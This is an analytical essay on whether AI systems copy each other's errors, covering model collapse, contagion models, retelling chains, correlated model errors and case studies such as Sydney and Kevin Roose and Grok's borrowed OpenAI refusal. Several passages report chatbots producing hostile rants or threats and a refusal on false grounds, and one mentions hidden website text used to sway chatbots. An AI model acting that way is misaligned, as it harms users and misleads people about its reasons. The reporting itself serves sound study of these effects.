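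Tracking a falsehood on the site would be difficult. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) traces the spread of information by looking for phrases of two to five words that appear in posts by different agents. This method can link posts that share only a common expression, and it misses claims that an agent has reworded. It also does not check whether the claims are true. Posts and replies do not show which agents read a claim and saved it without posting about it, as the agents in the replica did. None of these studies followed a false claim from one agent's post into another agent's later work.

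The simulations are therefore a weak guide to how often this happens on Moltbook. In most of them, the agents had to consider the false claim, often repeatedly and with little else to read, whereas an agent on a busy forum may never see it. The test with one false post in 20 comes closest to a real forum, but Zhang and colleagues warn that their replica cannot reproduce a live site's moderation and changing social dynamics. They also used an early version of OpenClaw, and a later update changed part of it. The experiments on debate and divided evidence probably apply better to small teams of agents, where each agent has to read what the others send and may have no other way to learn what they know.

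## Do errors grow as they are copied?

Most of the experiments with connected agents measured how many agents accepted a false claim. Few followed what happened to the claim itself over many rounds of copying. Researchers have studied that separately, using mathematical models and chains of retellings.

People who warn that errors "snowball" as AI systems copy one another may mean several things. A claim may reach more systems, as the invented wristband did. It may become more extreme, so that an accusation of rudeness turns into one of harassment. Or the systems' whole output, true and false, may become less varied, as when chatbots that retrieved articles based on their own answers ended up recommending identical lists. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a claim can spread widely without changing, and answers can become more alike while staying accurate.

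### Model collapse

The best-known warning is about the loss of variety. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if most of the training text for future models came from earlier models. They called the result model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses the rare parts of the original data, and in the late stage, its output varies much less and hardly resembles that data.

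To see the mechanism, suppose that people's heights follow a bell curve and that the "model" is just two numbers, the average height and the variance, which measures how widely heights are spread. A researcher draws *n* heights, calculates both numbers and uses them to generate *n* new heights. The researcher then discards the old heights and repeats the process with the new ones.

Samples always lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the variance calculated from them tends to be too small. With *n* samples, it is on average (*n* − 1)/*n* of the variance of the curve that produced them. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) also derive this familiar bias in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. With *n* = 100, each round keeps 99% of the expected variance, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰) and less than 1% after 500. With a million samples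 per round, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01%.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when calculating the variance corrects this bias but does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero, because random changes multiply from round to round. A fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the original, and a variance close to zero rarely recovers. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) reports that the variance takes roughly *n* rounds to vanish, which can be a long time because *n* is very large for real models.

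Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, and fine-tuned the next generation on the output. Later generations became worse at predicting the real articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline in prediction was minor when each round of training included a random tenth of the original text.

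Later generations of models mostly wrote text that the first model rated as likely, but they also wrote some that it would almost never have produced. Errors built up in this sense, but output such as a list of jackrabbits is not a false claim that anyone would repeat.

### When new data joins the old

In the bell-curve example, each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but on the web, new pages mostly add to the old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases by training sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors on unseen stories rose with each round when each model's stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. Replacement still did worse with equally large datasets, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference.

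The team also worked out the mathematics for a simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let *c* be the expected error of the first fit. After *n* rounds of replacement, the expected error is *c* × *n*. If the data accumulate instead, it is *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds about 1.64*c*. The sum grows slowly because the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the accumulated total, so their noise moves the fit by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. After 100 rounds, the expected error is 100*c* with replacement and about 1.63*c* with accumulation. This proof covers only the average error. For this kind of model, *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that, with probability one, the error grows without limit under replacement but not under accumulation.

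Avoiding collapse in this sense means that the error stops growing, but some detail can still be lost. In an experiment with generated faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors rose slowly even when the data accumulated. The faces still varied in major respects, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and other accessories.

Developers also cannot train every new model on everything ever written. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, therefore let the data accumulate but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. Errors grew faster than with full accumulation but more slowly than with replacement, and usually levelled off. For full accumulation, they calculated that the variance of the bell curve settles at sin(π/√*n*)/(π/√*n*) of its original value, which is about 98% when *n* = 100.

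Some results are less encouraging. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calculates that a model stays close to the original data only if there is exponentially less synthetic data than real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persisted even when real data was mixed in. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the disagreement is partly about definitions. An error that levels off above its starting point counts as success under one definition and collapse under another.

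Turgeman and Tirer analysed a set-up closer to the web. In each round, a mixture of real and generated samples joins the old data, and the samples are not marked as real or generated. They proved that the fitted bell curve still approaches the true one if any fixed share of the new samples, however small, is real. As long as less than half of the new data is generated, the squared error of the average falls at the same rate as with real data alone. But when 90% is generated, halving that error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much.

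Estimates that a third to a half of new English pages contain AI text would put the web near or just below this threshold. The comparison is loose because a bell curve is far simpler than language and many of those pages are only partly machine-written. Checking synthetic data can also make up for a shortage of real data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that models retrained on synthetic data do not collapse if an outside verifier, such as a person or a better model, checks the data.

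### What happens to one false claim

Both the warning and the reply are about error or variety averaged over everything a model produces, so neither implies that a particular falsehood will spread. Suresh and colleagues analyse a simple case that shows this. Suppose that a share *p* of the *n* documents in a corpus state some claim. A model learns that share and writes *n* new documents, each of which states the claim with probability *p*. The new documents replace the old ones, and the process repeats.

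Chance moves the share of documents that state the claim up or down in each round, but the expected share stays the same. In the end, either every document states the claim or none does, and the probability that all of them do equals the starting share, *p*. A claim that starts in 1% of the documents therefore has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of spreading to all of them, whether it is true or false.

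A claim can take many rounds to disappear. If it appears λ times in the original corpus, the probability that it survives *k* rounds is at least 1 − e^(−λ/*k*). For a claim that starts in ten documents, this probability is at least 63% after ten rounds and at least 9.5% after a hundred.

Accumulation protects rare falsehoods from this process as well as rare facts. A page with an invented accusation stays in the collection, and one such page hardly affects a model's average error. A developer can therefore avoid model collapse entirely and still train on the accusation. The accusation's share of the collection may rise, depending on whether people and machines copy it more often than they reject it, a factor these models leave out.

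### A model of contagion

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, two economists at Paris-Saclay, add copying and rejection. In their model, people learn from one another and from AI systems, and developers retrain the AI systems on what people circulate. Let *s* be the average distortion in what people believe, meaning its distance from the truth, and *q* the distortion in what AI systems produce. Leaving out differences between individuals, the two equations are:

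next *s* = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α*s* + μ(1 − κ)*q*]

next *q* = γ*q* + (1 − γ)*s*

Here μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and α is how strongly social networks amplify distortion, for instance through resharing. Verification or forgetting removes a share δ of all distortion in each period. Filters remove a share κ of the AI systems' distortion before it reaches people. In the second equation, γ is the weight that retraining gives to older data. Bos and Bosi call this equation the AI multiplier, because it describes how errors that people may have learned from AI systems return to those systems.

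Distortion dies out if (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] is below 1, and grows without limit if it is above 1. Here δ is the share of distortion that verification removes, μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, κ is how much they filter that information, and α is the factor that multiplies distortion in the rest of their information. If α is 1.2, half of people's information comes from AI and nobody filters it, the bracketed part is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. If verification then removes 20% of distortion, the product is 0.88 and distortion dies out. If it removes only 5%, the product is 1.045 and distortion grows. Dividing people into like-minded groups doesn't change this threshold, but it makes distortion last longer.

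Bos and Bosi overstate how well their equations support their conclusion that greater reliance on AI requires stronger filtering. Without filters, the part in square brackets is a weighted average of α and 1. So if verification is strong enough to contain distortion in a society without AI, it is also strong enough once AI arrives, even with no filtering.

In this model, relying more on AI helps if people's own networks amplify errors faster than verification removes them, because the AI systems pass on the average distortion of their training data without amplifying it. With α at 1.3 and verification at 10%, filters must remove 64% of the AI systems' distortion when AI supplies a fifth of people's information, but less than 2% when it supplies three-fifths.

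The risk comes from AI's effect on verification. In an extension of the model, people choose how much effort to put into checking, and Bos and Bosi assume that checking becomes less beneficial as AI use and AI errors increase. If verification drops from 20% to 5% as a result, a society that was absorbing errors can start to amplify them, as in the example above. This assumption is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and does not measure the effect. The model also tracks an average, so it does not distinguish many people with a slightly false belief from a few people with a wildly false one.

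### An illustration with invented numbers

A simpler formula can follow a single claim. Let *e* be the share of pages on some subject that state a false claim. In each round, copying multiplies that share by *r*, new and independent errors add *b*, and filters remove a share *v* of the false pages:

next *e* = (1 − *v*) × (*r* × *e* + *b*)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose *r* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.01. If filters remove 10% of the false pages, the existing share grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 in each round, and new errors add to it. Starting from zero, the claim is on 13% of pages after ten rounds and 41% after twenty. If filters remove 30%, the factor is 0.84, and the share settles at about 4.4%, the solution of *e* = 0.84*e* + 0.007.

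| Share of false pages filtered (*v*) | Growth factor per round | Share of pages with the claim in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | Keeps growing |
| 10% | 1.08 | Keeps growing |
| 20% | 0.96 | 20% |
| 30% | 0.84 | 4.4% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.25% |

The threshold is 1 − 1/*r*, or about 17% in this example. Just above it, a small improvement in filtering makes a large difference, so the rumour-mill view and the view that filtering keeps errors rare could both be right about different subjects. In a data void, *r* is probably higher, because a search tool has little else to return.

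It also matters whether systems keep making the error independently. If *b* were zero and filters removed 30%, the claim would die out, halving about every four rounds. With a steady supply of new errors, the claim never disappears, so some of the remaining pages will always come from new mistakes rather than copying.

The formula works only while *e* is small, since a share cannot exceed 100% and copying must slow as fewer pages remain without the claim. Because *e* is a share, filters lower it only if they remove false pages at a higher rate than true ones. Graf and colleagues tested training-data filters that removed nearly all the planted text, but the filters removed ordinary comments at almost the same rate, so the planted text's share fell by only about 24%.

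None of the experiments on training, retrieval or agents measured *r* for a real claim. The formula also describes only how far a claim spreads, and a claim can spread without any change in its wording.

### Models that retell a text in sequence

Krueger and Osler's idea of feral gossip includes the stronger claim that gossip grows harsher as it passes between bots. Experiments based on the children's game of telephone can test part of this. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues gave a model a text written by a person, passed the model's version to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeated this until the text had been retold 50 times. They used 20 texts and six models from three companies. In each chain, the model was told either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They ran five chains for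 each combination of text, model and instruction, for a total of 1,800.

Software scored every version for toxicity (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. Toxicity fell very quickly to almost zero, the opposite of what the feral account would predict. Positivity changed little when the models rephrased the text, but tended to end higher when they had more freedom.

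The team also looked for attractors, values that chains approach wherever they start, by fitting a line that predicts the score after 50 retellings as *I* + *k* × (the starting score). If *k* is between −1 and 1, further retelling moves the score towards *I*/(1 − *k*), and the pull is stronger the closer *k* is to zero. With invented values of 0.02 for *I* and 0.2 for *k*, a text with a toxicity of 0.9 would score 0.2 after 50 retellings and 0.06 after 100, approaching 0.025. In the experiment, the pull was stronger for toxicity than for the other three properties, and stronger when models continued a text than when they rephrased it.

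A single retelling often predicted the rest of the chain poorly. When the models wrote new texts inspired by the one they were given, Mistral-7B's first version was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine retellings Llama's was much less toxic than Mistral's. Errors or biases too small to notice in one answer can therefore matter after many, as the rumour-mill view holds, although in this case the change was an improvement.

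Companies fine-tune chatbots to avoid abusive language, which may explain part of the result. Fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the pull towards low toxicity, but versions of two models that had not been fine-tuned settled at similar levels.

A polite text can still contain a serious accusation. ChatGPT's story about Turley needed no rude words, and dropping "allegedly" from a retelling makes a claim more serious without making its language more toxic. Perez and colleagues did not measure whether claims became more serious or less true, so their results are evidence against the idea that bots grow more abusive but don't show whether their accusations get worse.

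Earlier work gives some reason to think that errors might grow as they are copied. Perez and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which models that retold stories showed biases similar to people's, including a preference for negative and threatening information. This may answer the objection that nothing would make a model favour the juicier version of a story. A model that keeps the criticism and leaves out the praise produces a harsher account of somebody, even if it invents nothing and stays polite. But a story can escalate only so far this way, because leaving things out cannot turn rudeness into harassment.

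Results may also depend on the instructions agents receive. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible" can make it look more stable than it would otherwise be. To test this, the paper repeated another telephone experiment with GPT-3.5, running 100 chains of 15 retellings for each of three instructions: be as accurate as possible, simply relay the message, and be as inaccurate as possible.

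Instructions also matter outside the laboratory. A chatbot that summarises a page is doing something close to rephrasing, while a program that writes clickbait from it has instructions to make it more striking. If the clickbait is harsher than the original story, the cause may be the person who wrote the instructions rather than a tendency of the model. Each model in a chain also sees only the latest version, whereas a chatbot with web search can compare several. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may keep more of the original meaning.

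A direct test would start each chain with an accusation against an invented person, then have people count the qualifications dropped and offences added at each step. Running the same chains with several models and with neutral instructions would show whether any escalation comes from the models themselves.

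## Can copying be told apart from a common source?

In a telephone experiment, researchers know which model wrote each version of the text and which model read it next. Outside the laboratory, an observer usually sees only that two chatbots give the same false answer. One may have copied it from the other, or both may have taken it from a common source. They may also have made the same mistake separately, because companies train their models on much the same text and with much the same methods.

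Agreement between chatbots is stronger evidence of copying when they rarely agree without it. Suppose an observer initially sees a 10% chance that one chatbot copied the other, and assumes that copying would always produce the same answer. If unconnected chatbots that are both wrong give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, agreement on a wrong answer raises the chance of copying only to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 16%. If they gave the same wrong answer only 0.1% of the time, the chance would rise to about 99%.

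### Models that err alike without contact

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models, each answering alone, to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

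Error correlation is the degree to which two models give the same wrong answers to the same questions. It was higher for more accurate models. In a statistical analysis of Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both miss. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. People who compare chatbots mostly compare the leading ones, whose remaining mistakes are the most alike.

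Some of this agreement would occur even if the models had no training text in common. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, so models would agree more often than if they chose among the wrong options at random. Mistakes in the answer key also increase agreement, because every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong for the same choice. Questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of a good model's errors than of a poor one's.

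Tempting wrong options can't easily explain why two models on the Helm leaderboard agree so often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both failed about 22% of the questions, roughly 3,000 in all, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. Such close agreement suggests some connection between the models or a mix-up in the leaderboard's data, but the answers alone can't show which.

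Multiple-choice tests leave few ways to be wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) instead used open-ended questions that ask for rough numerical estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen freely available models answered 529 of them without communicating. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means in perfect step. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only a minor part of the correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič write that the correlations "do not identify the cause", which could be similar training text, the nature of the questions or mistakes in the answer key. They checked the answer key and concluded that its mistakes were not the main cause.

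The highest figures come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of a yes on each of 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already settled. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlations between the errors of any two models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. They averaged 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

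That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, so two programs' errors on the same questions can correlate even if their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the questions turn out yes, and two programs each answer with a random number between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each program's numbers have a variance of 1/12, so the errors correlate at (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75, which is about the same as the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors. Comparing the forecasts separately for questions that ended in yes and in no would remove this effect.

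### What a second opinion is worth

Correlated errors reduce the value of asking several models. Suppose *n* answers each have an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors correlates at ρ. The error of their average has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. With *m* fully independent answers it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

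Fortuna and Bertalanič credit this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. With three models and a ρ of 0.78, it gives 3/2.56, or about 1.2.

| Error correlation (ρ) | 3 models | 9 models | 30 models | Limit with any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | None |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

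The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so adding more models soon stops helping. The figure of 1.2 for Spiro's three models holds whatever caused the correlation, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the forecasts contain. But because the figure holds for any cause, it is not evidence that the models share a source, and three random-number generators would also score exactly 1.2.

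When a user asks a second chatbot whether a claim is true, the danger is that both accept the same falsehood. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose each of two models accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1%. With a correlation of 0.25, the value the team measured for models' text answers, both accept about 3.3%. The second model therefore accepts about a third of the false claims that the first accepted, instead of a tenth. The models in the study were often much less accurate than this. For some pairs, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false.

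Choosing models from different companies may not reduce false agreement much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly. This is possible because, in the formula, the second model's own error rate matters at least as much as its independence, and a less closely related model may be less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues also cite work in which a panel of nine leading models, acting as judges, was equivalent to about two independent votes.

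A model that grades other models has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. Discussion doesn't fix this either. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate among copies of a model reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged.

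A user can find some shared errors without knowing the truth by asking about a claim and its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, both must be wrong about one of them. But this test misses models that accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. With rumours, consistent errors are probably more common than contradictory ones, since a chatbot that repeated the accusation against Turley would also deny that his record was clean.

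Agreement between two chatbots is modest evidence that a claim is true, and modest evidence that one copied the other. Disagreement is more useful, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. If both cite web pages, checking whether the citations lead back to the same original is more informative than counting how many chatbots agree.

### The Roose case again

Krueger and Osler present the hostile answers about Kevin Roose as gossip that spread from bot to bot. For that to be right, four things would have to be true:

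1. One chatbot produced the judgement that Roose was manipulative or sensationalist.
2. Somebody published that output where a crawler or search tool could find it.
3. The text got into a second chatbot's training data or search results in time.
4. The second chatbot would not have made the same judgement without it.

Nobody has established that the other models copied Sydney. Even under Roose's theory, in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), they learned from stories people had written about Sydney, which would be a common source.

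The argument that the charges originated with a chatbot depends on there being no human source. Krueger and Osler knew of no human critic who had made the same charges, but at least one did so within about a week of Roose's article. The technology site Pirate Wires called the published conversation "dishonest in its framing and execution". It in effect accused Roose of sensationalism, and came close to accusing him of manipulation, by saying that he set out to terrify his readers and steered the chatbot with leading questions until it produced the quotations he wanted.

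Some of the criticism was also published early enough for Llama 3 to have been trained on it. According to Zvi's *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the training text for the largest Llama 3 model ran to the end of 2023, ten months after Roose's conversation with Sydney. No outsider knows whether that text included the Pirate Wires article, or which version of Llama 3 wrote the "I hate Kevin Roose" answer. Defector's *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?* followed OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o in May 2024, too late for that training run, but a chatbot with web search could have found it. Two scathing articles do not establish Bjarnason's claim that hostility is the usual response to Roose's name online, but they remove the main reason for ruling out people as the source.

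The wording of the question could also explain the rant. Longreads quotes the prompt given to Llama 3: "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" It presupposes that the chatbot has feelings about him, and "these days" suggests a history between them. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever premise a partner offers and build on it. He reads the original Sydney transcript this way. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free only after Roose brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self" and asked it to describe its own, as unfiltered as possible.

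A model can also play a hostile character towards people it has read nothing about. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a prompt that made Microsoft's Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI and threaten ordinary users with torture and death. Similarly, Llama 3 needed only the widely reported facts about Sydney to play an aggrieved chatbot, and its rant fits that role, since it lists the wrongs that Roose supposedly did to Sydney. Role-play prompted by the question seems the most likely explanation for the rant. Ordinary human criticism would be enough to explain Gemini's milder remark about sensationalism.

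Supporters of the transmission view could argue, but don't, that Llama 3 could have learned from Sydney's own words, because the Times published the whole transcript online. Early in the conversation, Sydney complained that people sometimes "try to test me or trick me or manipulate me". If Llama 3's training data included the transcript, one company's chatbot did influence another's, through a newspaper. But the complaint was about users in general, and Sydney made it well before it declared its love for Roose, so Llama 3 would still have had to apply it to him.

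Several simple tests could have narrowed down the cause in 2024. Someone could have put the same question to each chatbot a hundred times, since friends send in screenshots of the most striking answers. They could have asked about other technology reporters and an invented one, and replaced "How do you feel about" with "What have critics written about". They could also have asked a model whose training ended before February 2023, where hostility would have ruled out the Sydney story as the cause. None of the published accounts describes such a comparison, or a search of any training data for the phrases in the answers. Chatbots with web search may also have retrieved text about Roose while answering. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* describes how Roose tried to improve his reputation with chatbots by adding invisible text to a website.

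### Errors that work as tracers

Some errors are so odd that two systems are unlikely to make them independently. Scholars who compare old manuscripts use such errors to work out which copies are related, and an odd error in a chatbot's answer can help trace false information in the same way.

In December 2023, shortly after xAI released Grok widely, a security tester named Jax Winterbourne posted a screenshot of the chatbot refusing a request. Grok's stated reason was that the request went against OpenAI's use case policy, according to ccstartup's *Elon Musk's new AI bot, Grok, causes stir* (2023). This would have been an ordinary refusal from ChatGPT, but it was false when Grok repeated it, because Grok belongs to a rival company and has no duty to follow OpenAI's policies.

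A common human source is unlikely here, because people write about OpenAI's policies but rarely turn down requests on OpenAI's behalf. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, also confirmed that the phrase came from ChatGPT's output, saying that the web was full of it and that xAI had accidentally collected some as training data. He denied that xAI had used OpenAI's code, which some users suspected, according to The Hindu. In the fuller statement printed by the Daily Dot, he added that the problem was very rare and that future versions would not have it.

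It is uncertain how the output got into Grok's training. At the time, Simon Willison thought it more likely that xAI had fine-tuned Grok on a dataset containing ChatGPT's answers. On 30 April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Sun Daily's *Musk admits OpenAI used to train xAI models* (2026) reports that he admitted xAI had used OpenAI's technology to help build its own models. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models* describes a less definite exchange. Asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Musk answered that AI companies generally do this, and when the lawyer took that as a yes, he replied "Partly". The testimony makes Willison's explanation more plausible, but it doesn't settle what happened in 2023, because Musk gives no date in these reports.

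Under either explanation, text from one company's chatbot changed what another company's chatbot wrote, so this case is much better evidence of transmission through training than the Roose case. But it is weak evidence of how easily a rumour spreads. ChatGPT had produced such refusals for a year, for a huge number of users, whereas a rumour about one person may appear on only a few pages.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is just as odd but has a different history. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) traced the phrase, which has no scientific meaning, to two unrelated accidents. Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s ran two columns of text together, joining "vegetative" to "electron". Decades later, the phrase appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and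 "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error remained in GPT-4o and also appeared in Claude 3.5, which a different company made. The team compared public information about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely place where the models picked up the phrase.

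When two AI systems make the same odd error, the oddness can rule out coincidence, but it can't show whether one copied the other or both drew on a common source. That takes other evidence. For Grok's refusal, the evidence was in the text, which included the name of the company it came from. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both made the microscopy mistake, but people had published the phrase before chatbots were in wide use, which makes a common source more likely.

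Even this case may involve both copying and a common source. The phrase became more frequent in papers during the 2020s. If some researchers wrote those papers with the help of a chatbot that had learned the phrase, later models could have learned it partly from earlier ones. The comparison with GPT-2 and BERT can't separate the two explanations. It is also an imperfect control, because those models are much smaller than GPT-3 and might have failed to reproduce the phrase even if they had seen it in training.

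### What a decisive test needs

A researcher could plant a false claim and track it instead of waiting for one to spread by accident. Bixonimania came close, with its invented name and known dates, but people wrote the original papers and no experiment compared exposed models with unexposed ones. A better test would start with a harmless claim that is hard to guess, such as a five-digit number of steps in a fictional lighthouse. A model that had never seen the number would have about a one in 100,000 chance of giving it.

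Suppose a research team invents 40 such claims, publishes 20 at random and keeps the other 20 private. It later asks a model about all of them. If the model gives the right number for six claims, all of them published, the probability of that split by chance is about 1%. The private claims act as a control, which the Roose case lacked. The team should run the test both with and without web search to separate training from retrieval.

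If a model repeats a published claim, that shows only that it picked up the claim, not that the claim came from another AI system. To show that it did, researchers need to mark the other system's answer. They could give the claim to one chatbot, change a single digit in its answer, and publish only the changed version. A second chatbot that gives the changed number must have got it from the published answer or a copy of it. If the original number were also on the web, the number the second chatbot gave would show which version it had used.

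The team also needs to record when each page went online and when crawlers visited it, and compare these dates with the end of each model's training data. An answer given before a page went online cannot have come from it. Spiro used similar reasoning to test whether human forecasters had begun to copy chatbots. Before ChatGPT's release, people's errors across five subject areas already followed much the same pattern as the models' errors (a correlation of 0.87), and afterwards the resemblance disappeared. That fits models learning their biases from people better than the reverse, though five subject areas are very few.

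Spiro also found that people's forecasts on 179 open questions moved towards the models' predictions after ChatGPT came out. But people and models were both moving towards the true outcome, which acted as a common source. After Spiro allowed for this, the models' separate influence could not be distinguished from zero. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

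The best control is a second copy of the model, trained the same way on the same text but without the planted pages. Only the developer can make one for a leading chatbot, at great expense. Outsiders can use an older version, which has the same drawback as GPT-2. Some research groups publish their training text along with their models, so outsiders could train a small one of these twice, with and without the planted pages.

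### Why the records are missing

To trace a rumour that has already spread, an investigator has to reconstruct the chain from whatever records exist, and there are few for the training route. Snoswell and colleagues point out that OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details of their training data, and that copyright takedowns have hampered efforts to reconstruct some of the datasets. Common Crawl is open to anyone, but Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, puts it at more than 9.5 petabytes and quotes its main crawl engineer, who rejects the idea that it contains the entire web. Finding a page there does not show that a developer's filters kept it, and a developer may have collected a missing page some other way.

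Paraphrasing makes copying hard to trace, even for someone who has the data. A search for exact wording or figures misses many copies, as it would have in the bushfire experiment, while a search for similar meaning also finds text that people wrote independently. Tracking a chatbot's accuracy does not help either. In the NAVER experiment, accuracy stayed about the same while machine-written pages replaced most of the sources.

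Text detectors only indicate whether a machine probably wrote a page. They work better for estimating how much machine-written text exists than for tracing a claim from page to page, and even those totals depend on how researchers use the detectors. The estimates from the two studies that applied the same main detector to Common Crawl differed about threefold. A detector that catches 72% of machine-written pages would flag all three pages in a machine-written chain only 37% of the time (0.72³), if its misses are independent. A flag also doesn't identify which model wrote the page or where the claim came from. A chatbot may have written up a rumour that a person invented, or invented one that a person later retyped.

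A watermark can identify the model that wrote a text. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model picks tokens from one half, called the green half, slightly more often. Ordinary text contains about 50% green tokens. Suppose watermarked text contains 65%. A 200-token passage would then have 130 green tokens, compared with about 100 expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 7. An excess of more than four standard deviations is very unlikely to be luck.

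A sentence of 20 tokens would contain 13 green tokens instead of the 10 expected by chance, a difference of only 1.3 standard deviations, which often occurs by chance. A rumour is often no longer than that. If a second model rewrites the text and keeps 30% of the 200 tokens, the expected number of green tokens falls to 109, again about 1.3 standard deviations above chance. The rewritten text may also carry the watermark of the second model's company, which would point to the last system in the chain and not to the first. The method also works only if the developer added a watermark and lets others check for it.

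Provenance labels are records attached to a document that identify who or what produced it. They can survive rewriting if each system that handles the text passes them on, but copying a sentence into a new page or a chat window normally loses the label. Someone also has to fill them in truthfully, which was the weak point of the source labels in the experiment on shared agent memory. Even an accurate label, which identifies who wrote the page, is of little use if the author does not record where each claim came from.

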